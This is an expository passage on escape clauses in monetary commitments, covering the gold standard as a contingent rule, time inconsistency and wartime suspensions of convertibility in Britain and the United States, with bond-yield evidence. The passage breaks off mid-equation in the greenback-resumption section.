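# Escape clauses in binding monetary commitments, and whether superintelligent enforcement could have them

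## What a monetary commitment promises and what an escape clause permits

A monetary commitment is a promise by a government or central bank about the future value of its money. Until well into the twentieth century, the usual promise was a fixed price in gold or silver. Later governments promised fixed rates against other currencies, or low inflation. Many of these promises had an escape clause, which is a written or unwritten provision that permits departure from a rule in exceptional circumstances without breaking it. The best-known case is the gold standard before 1914, under which a government at war could stop paying out gold on the understanding that it would start again afterwards. Economists began to model escape clauses formally in the late 1980s, mainly to find out whether the public could still trust a promise that had one.

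### Parity, convertibility and pegs

The US dollar of the early twentieth century is an example. In the Gold Standard Act, the U.S. Congress (1900) defined the dollar as 25.8 grains of gold, nine-tenths pure. A dollar therefore contained 23.22 grains of pure gold, and an ounce of gold, which is 480 grains, cost $20.67. This fixed price was the dollar's parity. Congress also gave holders of government notes the right to exchange them for gold coin at parity, a right called convertibility, and told the Treasury to keep a gold fund of $150 million to redeem the notes. If the fund fell below $100 million and the Treasury could not refill it by other means, it had to sell bonds.

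Convertibility holds the market price of gold to the parity. If gold traded above $20.67, anybody could take notes to the Treasury, collect gold and sell it at a profit. If gold traded lower, its owners could get more for it at the mint. Traders make these trades only while they expect the official price to hold, which is why the economist Lawrence Officer treats the credibility of the fixed price as the essence of a working gold standard.

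Two currencies that each have a fixed gold content also have a fixed price in each other. For the dollar and the British pound, this price was about $4.87 per pound. A country could instead promise a fixed rate against a currency that was convertible into gold, as the authorities in the Philippines did with the dollar from 1903. Such a promise is a currency peg, and the fixed rate is again a parity.

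Congress tied the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, to the gold standard when it created the bank in 1913. *Roosevelt's Gold Program*, by Richardson, Komai and Gou, explains that the Federal Reserve had to hold gold worth 40 percent of the currency it issued and convert that currency at $20.67 an ounce. Up to 60 percent of the currency could therefore have no gold behind it. The Federal Reserve could keep its promise as long as most people did not ask for gold at the same time.

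### Why governments tie their hands, and what it costs

Employers and workers agree on wages months ahead, and investors settle the price of a bond years before it falls due. The government is then tempted to devalue by surprise, because devaluation raises prices and lowers real wages, which leads firms to hire more people. It also lets the government repay its debts in cheaper money. But the public foresees this, so workers ask for higher wages and lenders for higher interest. A government that is free to devalue therefore ends up with extra inflation, which economists call the inflation bias, and no extra jobs. This happens because of time inconsistency, which means that the plan that was best when the government announced it is no longer best once people have acted on it.

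Bordo and Kydland (1992), in *The Gold Standard as a Rule*, point out that time inconsistency arises even when the government wants exactly what its citizens want and never changes its aims, because new policy cannot affect saving and lending decisions that people have already made. They describe an extreme case from a 1977 model by the economist Edward Prescott, in which a government that cannot commit itself always defaults on its debt to avoid levying harmful taxes. Lenders know this, so the debt is worth nothing and the government has to balance its budget in every period. Bordo and Kydland give patent law as an everyday parallel. Competition would bring down the price of an invention once it exists, so lawmakers bind themselves beforehand to protect the inventor. Kydland and Wynne, in *Alternative Monetary Constitutions and the Quest for Price Stability*, go as far as to interpret all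 monetary standards as more or less successful attempts to overcome time inconsistency.

The damage this temptation does in practice is less certain. Flood and Isard (1988), in *Monetary Policy Strategies*, thought the problem serious, partly because pressure groups in a democracy constantly push central banks towards choices that contradict what markets had been led to expect. But they declined to conclude that leaving central banks free to choose had produced too much inflation in the past.

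A rigid promise has drawbacks, most obviously in war. Military spending rises suddenly, and if the government tries to cover it from taxes alone, the high rates discourage work and investment just when the country most needs output. Borrowing and printing money spread the burden over more years. Under convertibility, though, each new note is another claim on the same stock of gold.

A banking panic also strains the promise, because people want gold instead of paper. In early 1933 Americans withdrew gold from a banking system they distrusted, and foreigners did the same because they feared a devaluation. The standard defence was to raise interest rates, which attracts gold but also makes credit more expensive during a panic. By March the Federal Reserve Bank of New York could no longer convert currency into gold, and President Franklin Roosevelt closed the banks. Richardson and colleagues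 report that most economic historians now credit the departure from gold with speeding the recovery. They give particular weight to work by Barry Eichengreen and Jeffrey Sachs, who found that recovery in most leading industrial countries began when each suspended the gold standard and let prices rise. This is good evidence that rigidity did economic harm, but weaker evidence for escape clauses, since the United States never returned to the old price of $20.67 an ounce.

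### Four regimes

A government that worries about both the temptation and the emergency can choose among four broad regimes.

| Regime | What it would mean for the dollar | Response to a shock | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discretion | The government picks whatever gold price looks best each year | Free to respond to anything | Inflation bias |
| Unconditional rule | $20.67 in all circumstances | None | Wars and panics hit with full force |
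| Full contingent rule | A list, drawn up in advance, of the right policy for every circumstance | Whatever the list prescribes | Nobody can write the list or check compliance |
| Simple rule with an escape clause | $20.67, except in an emergency | Only to large shocks | The public may doubt that the emergency is real or that the rule will return |

Flood and Isard compared all four in a single model. Larger shocks favour discretion over the unconditional rule, and a stronger temptation to inflate favours the rule, so neither is always better. The full contingent rule beats both. It cushions shocks as well as discretion does, and it adds no inflation bias because the government has settled its responses beforehand. A simple rule with an escape clause can also beat both discretion and the unconditional rule, but only under some conditions. Flood and Isard recommended that the authorities follow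 a precise rule in normal times and override it only in abnormal ones. They distinguished this from announcing a rule and then taking it lightly, which they thought governments had sometimes done.

One reason to settle for less than the full contingent rule is that nobody can foresee everything that belongs in it. Haubrich and Ritter (1996), in *Dynamic Commitment and Imperfect Policy Rules*, remark that no one is surprised that the Federal Reserve Act mentions neither Internet cash nor an oil crisis. Flood and Isard distinguish events that recur from events that do not. Central bankers have seen ordinary fluctuations often enough to turn their experience into a rule, but wars, market panics and sudden jumps in commodity prices are too rare for that. Economists broadly agreed in advance on the right response to a stock market crash like that of October 1987, yet central bankers were still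 unsure how much of the emergency money to leave in the system once share prices had settled.

The other difficulty is verifying compliance. If a central bank re-estimates its model of the economy every few months and adjusts its policy to fit, outsiders can hardly tell an honest adjustment from an excuse, particularly when the bank has information they cannot verify. Bordo and Kydland add that each further contingency makes a rule less transparent and leaves the public less sure that the government means to obey it. They think a practical rule names only the most important contingency, which under the gold standard was war.

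Economists have found the same obstacle in rules that limit government budgets. Debrun and Jonung (2020) argue that such a rule can have any two of simplicity, flexibility and enforceability, but not all three. They see escape clauses as part of the difficulty, because a clause tight enough to enforce needs careful definitions, which make the rule more complex. An escape clause is therefore a compromise that gives up most of the flexibility of a fully contingent rule to keep a promise that ordinary people can check.

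### Breach, amendment, withdrawal and expiry

Congress wrote an escape clause into US monetary law in 1913. Section 11(c) of the *Federal Reserve Act* let the Federal Reserve Board suspend the 40 percent gold reserve requirement for up to thirty days and renew the suspension for up to fifteen days at a time. The Board complied with the Act when it used this power. The clause covered only the size of the gold reserve and did not permit the Board to stop converting notes into gold.

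A breach is a departure that the promise did not allow. In June 1933 Congress voided the clauses in public and private contracts that guaranteed creditors repayment in gold or its equivalent. The Supreme Court upheld the decision, but a lawful act can still break a promise. The bonds that Congress authorised in 1900 were payable "in gold coin of the present standard value", and critics at the time called Roosevelt's gold policy a flagrant violation of solemn promises.

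An amendment changes the promise openly and for the future. The U.S. Congress (1945) cut the gold reserve required against Federal Reserve notes from 40 percent to 25 percent and kept the power to suspend the requirement temporarily. Lawmakers can also amend a parity. The coinage law of 1834, which Econlib reprints, put 232 grains of pure gold in the ten-dollar coin, about 6 percent less than the 1792 standard.

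A government that withdraws from an arrangement leaves without promising to return. Britain left the European Exchange Rate Mechanism, a system of pegged currencies, in September 1992 and never rejoined. An expiry date ends a promise on a day announced beforehand, whether or not there is an emergency. The Federal Reserve's temporary offers of dollars to nine foreign central banks in March 2020 expired this way at the end of 2021.

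Real episodes can move from one category to another. Roosevelt formally suspended the gold standard on April 20, 1933, using powers that Congress had granted only in March, after the panic had begun. Nobody holding dollars that summer could tell whether convertibility would return, or at what price. In January 1934 the government set a new parity of $35 an ounce, which left the dollar with 59 percent of its former gold value, according to Federal Reserve History's *Gold Reserve Act of 1934*. The apparent suspension had become a permanent change of parity. The difference matters to creditors because after a true suspension the old parity returns, and a patient holder eventually gets the gold.

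### Four questions for any escape clause

In *Fiscal Rules, Escape Clauses, and Large Shocks*, an International Monetary Fund note on budget rules, Gbohoui and Medas recommend limiting an escape clause's triggers to a short, clearly defined set of events outside the government's control, with numerical thresholds where possible. Section 11(c) fell well short of this standard because Congress named no triggering event and left the matter to the Board's judgement.

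In *Destabilizing Effects of Exchange-Rate Escape Clauses*, Obstfeld (1991) distinguishes binding escape clauses from discretionary ones. Under a binding clause, a rule fixes the conditions for exit and the policymaker has no say in whether they hold. Under a discretionary clause, the policymaker chooses when to leave and pays a penalty for doing so. Obstfeld notes that somebody still has to enforce the limits on exit in a binding clause, because a policymaker who would break an unconditional promise will also be tempted to ignore those limits.

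The exit cost is the penalty borne by whoever invokes the clause. Congress attached a tax to section 11(c), the text of which was printed in a newspaper, The Commoner (1914). The tax was at most 1 percent a year on the shortfall while the gold reserve stood between 40 and 32.5 percent. Below that, it was at least 1.5 percent, rising as the reserve fell further. The regional reserve bank paid the tax but had to add the same amount to its lending rates, so the cost fell on borrowers rather than on the Board that had chosen to suspend the requirement. The tax therefore restrained the Board indirectly at best, though higher rates did give borrowers a reason to complain about a long suspension.

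Section 11(c) set a time limit on each suspension but none on the number of renewals. Some budget rules have firmer terms for returning to compliance. Gbohoui and Medas cite Panama, where the government must comply again within three years, and Switzerland, where it must work off the extra deficits over the following six years. In the same note, they describe how Peru avoided such terms in 2020 by suspending its budget rule by decree instead of using the escape clause, which would have required the government to follow a path back to compliance.

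Recent experience suggests that the return to the rule is often the weakest part of an escape clause. Acalin, Alonso and colleagues (2025), in *Fiscal Guardrails against High Debt and Looming Spending Pressures*, found that more than two-thirds of countries with budget rules had revised them since the COVID-19 pandemic, and that compliance often failed to improve after the escape clauses expired. The clauses don't fully explain this, because noncompliance was already widespread before 2020. But many of these governments had no credible plan for getting back to their limits, and lenders seem to care whether there is one. Acalin and colleagues estimate that rules with strong correction mechanisms, meaning a timetable and measures fixed in advance, lower a government's borrowing costs by 0.3 to 0.75 percentage points.

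## The gold standard as a rule that could be suspended in war

Bordo and Kydland argue that Britain, the United States and France followed the gold standard before 1914 as a contingent rule. Under this rule, a government could suspend convertibility during a major war on the understanding that it would restore it at the original parity once the emergency had passed. Many recent budget rules have no such built-in commitment to return to the rule after a suspension.

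Earlier economists also called the gold standard a rule, meaning that it worked automatically. Gold flowed in or out of a country and the money supply followed, with little room for official judgement. For Bordo and Kydland, a rule is a way of tying a government's later decisions to its earlier ones. A suspension can be part of such a rule if the public knows beforehand when it will happen and how it will end. They see the gold standard mainly as a government's promise to its own citizens. In their view, fixed exchange rates with other gold-standard countries made that promise more credible but were secondary to it.

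### The rule and how a government breaks it

Suppose that a war begins at date h and ends at date e. Let z(t) equal 1 when the country is on the gold standard at time t, and 0 when it is not. Bordo and Kydland's rule is then:

- z(t) = 0 from h until e + d
- z(t) = 1 at all other times

Here d is a delay, the same after every war. If d is two years and a war lasts from 1800 to 1804, the government suspends convertibility in 1800 and restores it in 1806. The delay gives the government time to withdraw some of its wartime paper money and bring prices down. Otherwise, people might present more notes than it has gold to redeem. In Obstfeld's terms this is a binding escape clause, because the dates of the war determine when the suspension starts and ends.

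The government exercises discretion if, at date e + d, it looks at its finances and decides to stay off gold a little longer. It may still have war costs to pay, and returning to gold may require an unpopular tax. Bordo and Kydland count any deliberate departure from the plan as discretion, whatever excuse the government offers. They think the temptation is stronger when lenders have trusted the government and paid a high price for its bonds, because it can then repay them in depreciated paper money.

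Even when the government obeys the rule, people who see a war coming know that convertibility will stop, so they pay less for new government bonds than they would under an unconditional promise. Bordo and Kydland presume that easier wartime finance outweighs this cost.

Bordo and Kydland's formula describes an ideal that even the most compliant governments met only roughly. In practice, the delay d varied. Britain resumed convertibility about six years after the Napoleonic Wars ended in 1815, and the United States almost fourteen years after its Civil War ended in 1865. Bordo and Kydland themselves class Britain's repeated postponements after 1815 as discretion.

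### When a suspension keeps the promise

In *The Specie Standard as a Contingent Rule*, Bordo and Schwartz (1994) set out the conditions for suspending a specie standard, "specie" being gold or silver coin. The emergency must be well understood, which in practice means ordinary people can see it for themselves. A major war easily qualifies. They also argue for keeping the list of permitted emergencies short, because each extra one would give the authorities another pretext for doing what they already wanted to do.

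The authorities must not have caused the emergency. A central bank that prints too many notes and then runs short of gold can't use the shortage as an excuse. War fits this condition imperfectly, since governments choose to fight some wars, but hardly any government would start one just to avoid redeeming banknotes. Bordo and Schwartz are more doubtful about financial crises and falls in export prices. Either may have been an accepted reason to suspend, but outsiders have trouble telling whether bad luck or bad policy caused them.

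The suspension must also be temporary, lasting for the war and a reasonable period of adjustment. Finally, convertibility must return at the original parity. Bordo and Kydland's formula omits this last condition, because z(t) returns to 1 whatever the new price of gold, but that price is what matters to anyone who lent to the government during the war.

### Why the old parity matters to lenders

Suppose a government at war sells a bond that promises 100 paper dollars in five years and pays no interest. Lenders want to earn 5 percent a year in gold and care only about the average outcome. If the government has returned to the old parity when the bond falls due, 100 paper dollars are worth 100 gold dollars. If it has not, suppose they are worth only 50. The bond's value today is the expected payment in gold divided by about 1.276 (1.05 to the fifth power).

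| What lenders expect | Expected payment in gold | Value of the bond today in gold | Face value of bonds needed to raise $1 million in gold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certain return | $100 | $78.35 | $1.28 million |
| Even odds of return | $75 | $58.76 | $1.70 million |
| No return | $50 | $39.18 | $2.55 million |

A government that lenders trust completely can pay for the same army with half as many bonds. Paper money is similar. Bordo and Kydland treat wartime notes as government debt, which soldiers and suppliers accept more readily if they expect the notes to be worth their full face value in gold later.

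The table also shows why the government would be tempted to stay off gold. Once lenders have paid $78.35 for the bond, the government can repay them with money worth $50, less than two-thirds of what they lent. It gains by this only once, because if another war comes while people still remember, lenders will offer closer to $39.

Returning to gold at a lower parity does similar damage. If the government restores convertibility but cuts the gold content of the dollar by a quarter, the lender gets $75 in gold, which is no better than what the lender would get on average if the odds of a full return were even. Bordo and Schwartz therefore treat a devalued return as a breach of the rule, just like an unreasonable delay.

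A government might claim that the new parity only corrects an outdated one. Bordo and Kydland reply that the effect depends on whether people believe this. If they do, they will behave as though the new parity had applied from the start. But the government has a strong incentive to make the claim whether or not it is true, so people have good reason to doubt it. The advantage of the old parity is that everyone knew it before the war and can check whether the government has returned to it.

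Returning to the old gold parity after a war can be painful. If the paper dollar has sunk to 50 cents in gold, and prices in gold stay the same, prices in paper dollars have to halve. Farmers and manufacturers who borrowed during the war then owe dollars that are worth twice as much, so they tend to oppose the return, while creditors favour it. Bordo and Kydland cite Barry Eichengreen's view that Britain's return to the old parity in 1925 was a victory for creditors. France returned at a far lower parity in 1928, which Eichengreen interprets as a compromise between creditors and debtors.

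### War debt as insurance

The wartime exit resembles insurance that lenders sell to the government. Economists have worked this idea out most fully in Lucas and Stokey's (1983) *Optimal fiscal and monetary policy in an economy without capital*, where the government issues state-contingent debt, meaning its repayment depends on what happens. In one example, nobody knows when a war will come or how long it will last. The best plan is to pay nothing on the debt while the war continues, and lenders know this when they buy it.

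Hall and Sargent (2020), in *Debt and Taxes in Eight U.S. Wars and Two Insurrections*, give a simplified numerical example. A government spends 0.5 units in a year of peace and 1.2 in a year of war. The chance of war is 10 percent after a year of peace and 40 percent after a year of war. Lenders who hold the debt in peacetime earn 5.2 percent if peace continues and lose 5.1 percent if war breaks out. During a war, they lose 2.3 percent if it continues for another year and gain 8.4 percent if it ends. They earn about 4.2 percent on average in either situation, so they have no reason to feel cheated. The government can keep taxes at the same level in war and peace because its creditors bear the unexpected costs of war.

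No nineteenth-century bond had terms like these, but a suspension could produce a rough version of them, since a bond payable in paper money loses gold value when a war goes badly and recovers it when convertibility returns. Hall and Sargent looked for this pattern in American data. Bondholders had negative returns during the War of 1812, the Civil War, the First World War and the Korean War, and positive returns afterwards. In the model, bondholders take a loss at the very start of a war, but this happened only in the Korean War. One reason is that the United States had little debt when several of its wars began, so it had few creditors to share the shock.

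Bondholders earned an average real return of 12.0 percent a year after the War of 1812, 8.5 percent after the Civil War, and 5.5 percent after the First World War. After the Second World War, when Americans could no longer convert dollars into gold, bondholders lost an average of 1.4 percent a year in real terms. The end of convertibility can't be the whole explanation for that loss, because returns had been falling from war to war long before it, but the loss is consistent with the gold promise having protected creditors.

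Lucas and Stokey put the contingency into the debt itself. Herschel Grossman and John Van Huyck, in work from the late 1980s that Bordo and Kydland draw on, show how lenders and governments could rely on an understanding instead. They call a default excusable, rather than a repudiation, if it happens in bad circumstances that lenders can verify and that both sides had in mind when the loan was made. Lenders have already charged for that risk, so they go on lending. The prospect of losing lenders' trust deters governments from defaulting without such an excuse. The gold standard is closer to this model, because its wartime exit also rested on an understanding. Suspension in war was excusable, but staying off gold beyond the allowed delay was a partial repudiation.

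The lender still bears some risk in both models. *A Theory of War Finance* considers a state that may lose its sovereignty if defeated, in which case its lenders face complete repudiation. The bond above could therefore pay nothing, even if the government sincerely meant to return to gold.

### What held governments to the rule

A government that has agreed to excusable default must still be kept from defaulting more than the agreement allows. Lucas and Stokey thought a government could bind its successors by choosing the right mix of short-term and long-term debt, but Pierre Yared and his co-authors have since shown that this does not generally work. Bordo and Kydland point to reputation, law and the London capital market as restraints.

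Their case for reputation begins with the history of money. People had long used gold coin and accepted paper only because they could exchange it for gold, so they regarded any suspension of that exchange as temporary. A government that tried to make a suspension permanent would have damaged confidence in its own notes and paid more to borrow in the next war.

Formal models give this argument only qualified support. Bordo and Kydland cite work by V.V. Chari and Patrick Kehoe, which finds that trust alone generally can't sustain a government's best policy if there is a known last period, because the government has no reason to protect its reputation at the end. Without a last period, trust may sustain the policy, but usually as one of infinitely many possible outcomes. Reputation could therefore have kept Britain on the rule, but it didn't make it certain that any country would follow it.

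Before 1914, Sweden's constitution allowed parliament to change the gold-standard laws only by passing the same decision twice, with an election in between. A government that wanted to abandon gold permanently therefore had to go through an election first. Bordo and Schwartz note that a number of central banks elsewhere had a statutory duty to maintain convertibility. That is weaker protection wherever an ordinary majority can amend the statute.

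Countries that needed foreign loans had a further reason to keep their currencies convertible into gold. London was the largest capital market in the world, and governments believed that lenders there saw convertibility as a sign of sound finances. Japan, for example, used foreign loans to pay for its war with Russia seven years after it joined the gold standard. Britain had its own reasons to stay on gold. Foreigners held sterling as a substitute for gold, and London's banks and commodity markets profited from being at the centre of the system. The Bank of England's partial influence over interest rates in other European countries made it harder for them to follow policies that might have forced them off gold.

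It is hard to establish how much borrowers gained from London's favour. Bordo and Schwartz compared British investment in Argentina and the United States between 1865 and 1914, during periods on and off gold. They conclude only that following the rule may have had some influence on where the British invested.

### Whether there was a rule at all

No government enacted Bordo and Kydland's rule, so a sceptic could say that economists noticed some countries had returned to gold after their wars and called this a rule. Bordo and Kydland admit that a suspension under a contingent rule is hard to distinguish from a change of regime. They propose four kinds of evidence: what the monetary authorities said, what members of parliament debated, how often the country suspended, and whether people's decisions showed a change in their expectations.

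Official statements support the view that suspension was a temporary wartime exception more strongly for Britain than for the United States. The British order that stopped gold payments in February 1797 recommended resuming them by 24 June of the same year. The American laws that introduced inconvertible paper money in 1862 gave neither a date nor terms for convertibility. In the decade after 1810, few people in Britain proposed abandoning the old parity, whereas Congress argued about resumption for years and passed it by a majority of one. Lenders could hardly have regarded the American rule as settled when its support was so narrow.

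Some other countries suspended the gold standard so often that they probably weren't following a rule with a wartime exception. Italy adopted the gold standard in 1865, left it the next year, returned in 1883 and left again from 1894 to 1927. Its first suspension began with a war but continued because the government was running deficits. Argentina and Chile also went on and off gold, and Chile devalued when it returned in 1895. In the 1990 abstract of their paper, Bordo and Kydland conceded that such countries often treated the rule "more as a desirable goal than an operational constraint".

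The sample is small even for the leading countries. Bordo and Schwartz studied 21 countries and placed Britain, France, Germany and the United States at the core. By their account, these four suspended convertibility seven times between 1797 and 1914 because of war or revolution. Britain and France each returned at the old parity twice, and the United States did so once. After the First World War, France and Germany returned at lower parities. The Scandinavian countries, Australia and Canada returned at the old parity in the 1920s, which helps the thesis by adding cases from outside the core.

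France illustrates the sceptic's point best. It suspended convertibility in 1870 and 1914, both times because of war, but returned to the old parity only after the first suspension. Bordo and Schwartz think the public probably saw the 1914 suspension as permissible, and they treat the later devaluation as the breach. A lender in 1915 could not have known whether France would return to the old parity. Lenders did have some evidence after 1870, when the Bank of France limited its note issue and the exchange rate stayed close to parity.

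Historians also disagree about how to interpret Britain's suspension of gold convertibility from 1797 to 1821, which ended well. O'Brien and Palma (2020), in *Danger to the Old Lady of Threadneedle Street?*, describe it as a regime shift to paper money. They credit its success to the reputation the Bank of England had built over a century of prudent cooperation with the Treasury. Bordo and Kydland also rely on reputation, so the two accounts differ less than their labels suggest. But if lenders trusted the Bank in particular, another country could not have copied the result by adopting the same rule.

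Bond prices are the best answer to the charge of hindsight, because investors set them before anyone knew how a suspension would end. Payne, Szőke and colleagues (2024), in *Costs of Financing US Federal Debt Under a Gold Standard*, compared American bonds payable in gold with bonds payable in greenbacks, the inconvertible paper dollars of the Civil War. The greenback lost 60 percent of its value against gold during the war. Investors still accepted lower yields on greenback bonds than on gold bonds, which made sense only if they expected the greenback to recover. Payne and colleagues infer that investors expected it to trade one for one with the gold dollar after the war. The researchers had prices for only nine greenback bonds, most of them short-term, so they filled the gaps with a statistical model.

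Interest rates on Italian bonds suggest that lenders also watched what a government did while it was off gold. Bordo and Kydland report that Italy paid on average over 2 percentage points more interest than France during its first suspension, and almost nothing extra while it was on gold from 1884 to 1894. The gap returned to about 2 points in the early years of the second suspension, but fell to about half a point after 1902, while Italy was still off gold. By then the lira was close to its old parity with the franc and the budget was often in surplus.

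Bordo and Kydland's statistical test of inflation is less useful. They found that in Britain, the United States, France and Italy, high inflation in one year was a poor predictor of inflation in later years, as one would expect if people trusted the authorities not to keep inflating. They call this evidence only suggestive because the test is weak. The test also gives much the same result for Italy, which was off gold more than half the time, as for the countries that kept the rule.

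American bond prices support the formal rule on parity better than on timing, because lenders seem to have counted on a return to the old parity but had to guess when it would come. In *Costs of Financing US Federal Debt*, an earlier version of the same research, Hall, Payne and colleagues (2021) found that creditors expected a quick return during the Civil War and a slower one once it was over.

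## How the wartime suspensions worked out, 1797 to 1931

Three long suspensions are the fullest test of the contingent rule: Britain's from 1797 to 1821, America's from 1862 to 1879, and Britain's from 1914 to 1925. Each began in a major war and ended with a return to the old parity. But Bordo and Kydland's figures for the cost of each war show that the governments relied on paper money to very different degrees.

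| | Britain, 1797–1821 | United States, 1862–1879 | Britain, 1914–1925 |
|---|---|---|---|
| War spending paid from taxes | 58% | 21% | 32% |
| Paid from borrowing | 40.5% | 61% | 64% |
| Paid from new money | 1.5% | 18% | 4% |
| Time from end of war to return | About 6 years | Almost 14 years | About 6½ years |

The British figures for new money are low estimates, because they leave out the deposits that commercial banks created.

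### Britain, 1797 to 1821

In February 1797 Britain faced the threat of a French invasion. Customers rushed to withdraw their money from country banks, the Bank of England's gold reserve ran down, and on 26 February the government allowed the Bank to stop redeeming its notes for gold. The emergency was therefore partly a banking panic, although the war itself was beyond doubt. Chadha and Newby point out in *'Midas, transmuting all, into paper'* that the suspension protected both the government and the Bank. The government could borrow from the Bank without draining its gold, and the Bank, a private company, no longer had to find gold for its noteholders. Both had reasons to prolong the suspension, which people had expected to last a few months.

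The pound held up fairly well at first. Antipa and Chamley (2017), in *Monetary and Fiscal Policy in England during the French Wars (1793-1821)*, report that between 1797 and 1811 government revenue, helped by Britain's first income tax, covered all spending except interest. Banknotes lost value against gold when the war intensified in 1809 and 1810 and the budget outlook worsened. In the last years of the war the Bank bought large amounts of government debt, and by 1813 prices were roughly 40 percent higher than before the suspension.

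In 1810 a parliamentary committee blamed the depreciation on the Bank for issuing too many notes. In its Bullion Report, the committee recommended that Britain return to gold at the old parity in two years, even if the war was still going on. The government refused. It could have argued that it needed paper money to fight, but according to Bordo and Kydland, ministers feared that argument would weaken confidence in the pound at home and abroad. Instead they disputed the depreciation and listed causes that had nothing to do with banknotes. Ministers evidently thought the public's expectation of a return to gold was worth protecting.

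After the war ended in 1815, the authorities set 1816 and then 1818 as the date for resuming convertibility. Each time the Bank asked for a postponement because the exchange rate was unfavourable. The historian Larry Neal thinks the Bank feared losing its gold as foreign investors took their money back to the continent. Each delay made people less sure that convertibility would ever return. One defence of the government is that the war wasn't really over until 1818, when France had paid its reparations and the Allied armies went home. By that count, full convertibility returned about three years after the war, not six.

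In July 1819 Parliament passed Peel's Act, which set a timetable for resuming convertibility. From February 1820 the Bank would redeem its notes in gold bars, at first for more than the old price, and by May 1823 it would pay out coin at the old parity. The government agreed to buy back securities from the Bank so that it could reduce its note issue. Full convertibility returned in 1821, two years early.

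The return was easier for the Treasury than for much of the population. Military spending fell from 20 to 5 percent of national income, which left large budget surpluses. But unemployment rose from 5 to 17 percent in the depression of 1816, and falling prices hurt farmers and the manufacturers of Birmingham, who called for a lower parity. Antipa and Chamley stress that these people had little political say. Registered voters made up a wealthy 1.5 percent of the population, and many of them held government debt. New laws also made public protest illegal. Britain therefore kept its promise under a political system in which creditors had far more power than the people hurt by the return.

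Bordo and White (1990), in *British and French Finance During the Napoleonic Wars*, tested whether the promise had limited the government while it was off gold. They treat printing money as a tax, because it lowers the value of the money people already hold. The harm from any tax grows faster than its rate, so a government with no promise to keep would pay for a war by raising both ordinary taxes and money creation moderately and spreading the burden over many years. Economists call this revenue smoothing. Tax smoothing is the narrower policy of spreading only the ordinary taxes.

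Bordo and White found that Britain smoothed its taxes but did not smooth its combined revenue from taxes and money creation. They infer that the commitment to return to gold stopped the government from behaving like one with a permanent paper currency. This inference is reasonable, but their test can't identify the government's motive, because the income tax might have reduced the need to print money whatever ministers thought about gold.

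In *A Tale of Two Currencies*, Bordo and White (1991) ask why Britain, the financially stronger country, left gold, borrowed heavily and let prices rise, while France followed more orthodox policies. They argue that Britain had a good reputation to draw on, whereas France had defaulted on its debts before the Revolution and destroyed a paper currency during it, so Napoleon had to rely mainly on taxes. On this account, an escape clause is of little use to a government that isn't already trusted.

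Trust in Britain was not complete either. Bordo and Kydland write that everybody viewed the suspension as temporary, but Antipa and Chamley describe the return to gold as uncertain and dependent on the outcome of the war. Both accounts can be true, because a merchant in 1810 could believe that the government meant to restore the old parity and still be unsure whether the war would end in a way that made this possible.

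### The United States, 1862 to 1879

The American suspension also began with trouble at the banks. Calomiris (1992), in *Greenback Resumption and Silver Risk*, traces it to December 1861, eight months into the Civil War. The Treasury published surprisingly bad budget figures, and a naval dispute raised the threat of war with Britain. Banks held large amounts of government debt, and when it lost value they stopped paying out gold. The Treasury then stopped too. In 1862 the government began to issue greenbacks, which creditors had to accept for private debts but importers could not use to pay tariffs. At its lowest, in July 1864, a greenback dollar was worth less than 37 cents in gold.

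After the war, Congress passed the Contraction Act of April 1866 to withdraw greenbacks gradually so that the dollar could return to its old gold parity. Prices fell, the public protested, and Congress repealed the Act in February 1868. For the next seven years, supporters of a rapid return fought a loose alliance of opponents. Some did not want gold at all, others wanted it at a lower parity, and a third group accepted the old parity but preferred to wait until the economy had grown enough to need all the greenbacks in circulation.

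Neither side won for long. In March 1869 Congress pledged to repay the principal of government bonds in gold. The Supreme Court ruled in 1870 that the laws behind the greenbacks were unconstitutional, and reversed itself in 1871. The Treasury reissued $26 million of retired greenbacks in 1873, but President Ulysses Grant vetoed a bill to expand the money supply in April 1874. The outgoing Republican Congress passed the Resumption Act in January 1875, which required convertibility to resume on 1 January 1879. The Treasury met that deadline, at the old parity.

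The 1869 pledge probably mattered more than it seems to, because a government that owes gold can't reduce the burden of its debt by keeping the greenback's value low. Calomiris found that the more the government relied on debt payable in greenbacks, the less people believed its promise to resume gold payments. News about the government's choice between gold and greenback debt moved the price of gold, while the quantity of greenbacks had little effect on it.

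#### What bond prices implied about the return

Calomiris, like Payne and colleagues, compared yields on gold and greenback bonds to estimate how fast investors expected the greenback to recover. If investors expected it to gain 2 percent a year against gold, a greenback bond should yield about 2 percentage points less than an equally safe gold bond. But the greenback bonds in the comparison were railroad bonds, which were riskier than the government's gold bonds and so paid extra.

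He therefore used the second half of 1878 as a baseline. By then the return was only months away, so investors had almost no further appreciation to look forward to, and the remaining gap in yields reflected railroad risk. The calculation for any earlier half-year was:

- yield gap = yield on gold bonds − yield on greenback bonds
- expected appreciation = yield gap in that half-year − yield gap in late 1878
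- forecast error = expected appreciation − actual average appreciation per year until 1881, when the gold bonds fell due

Suppose gold bonds yield 5.5 percent and greenback bonds 6 percent in some half-year, a gap of −0.5 percentage points. If the gap in late 1878 is −2.2, subtracting it from −0.5 shows that investors expect the greenback to gain 1.7 percent a year. If it actually gains 1.5 percent a year, the forecast error is 0.2. An error of zero means investors correctly expected a full return to parity, and a negative error means they expected less than a full return.

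Calomiris first published these estimates in 1988, for the twenty half-years from 1869 to 1878. Most errors were close to zero. The two large exceptions were 1.53 in the first half of 1869 and −1.46 in the first half of 1876. Bordo and Kydland attribute the first to the new pledge to repay bonds in gold and the second to fears about the coming presidential election.

The figure for 1869 can't measure confidence in the old parity. An extra 1.53 percent a year until 1881 would have raised the greenback to about a fifth above its gold value, and no one had reason to expect that. In the 1992 paper, Calomiris concludes that the positive errors before 1873 probably reflect a mistake about railroad risk. The financial panic of 1873 made railroad bonds look more dangerous, so a baseline from 1878 overstates the risk that investors saw in 1869. Calomiris makes a rough correction by assuming that the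 extra yield for that risk was 1.1 points before the panic and 2.2 points afterwards. This reduces the error for early 1869 to about 0.4, but it also changes an error of zero before the panic to −1.1, so the near-zero errors of the early 1870s are weaker evidence of trust than they first appeared.

With this correction, Calomiris finds that investors were relatively pessimistic in 1871, in 1873 and early 1874, and in early 1876. Each time, politicians or the Treasury had cast doubt on the return, which suggests that bond investors followed the political struggle closely.

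The figure for early 1876 does not depend on the correction. Over the five years to 1881, a shortfall of 1.46 percent a year adds up to about 7 percent, so investors on average expected a greenback to end up worth about 93 cents in gold. A simple equation from Calomiris's model helps to interpret this:

expected price of a gold dollar in greenbacks = a × 1 + (1 − a) × P′

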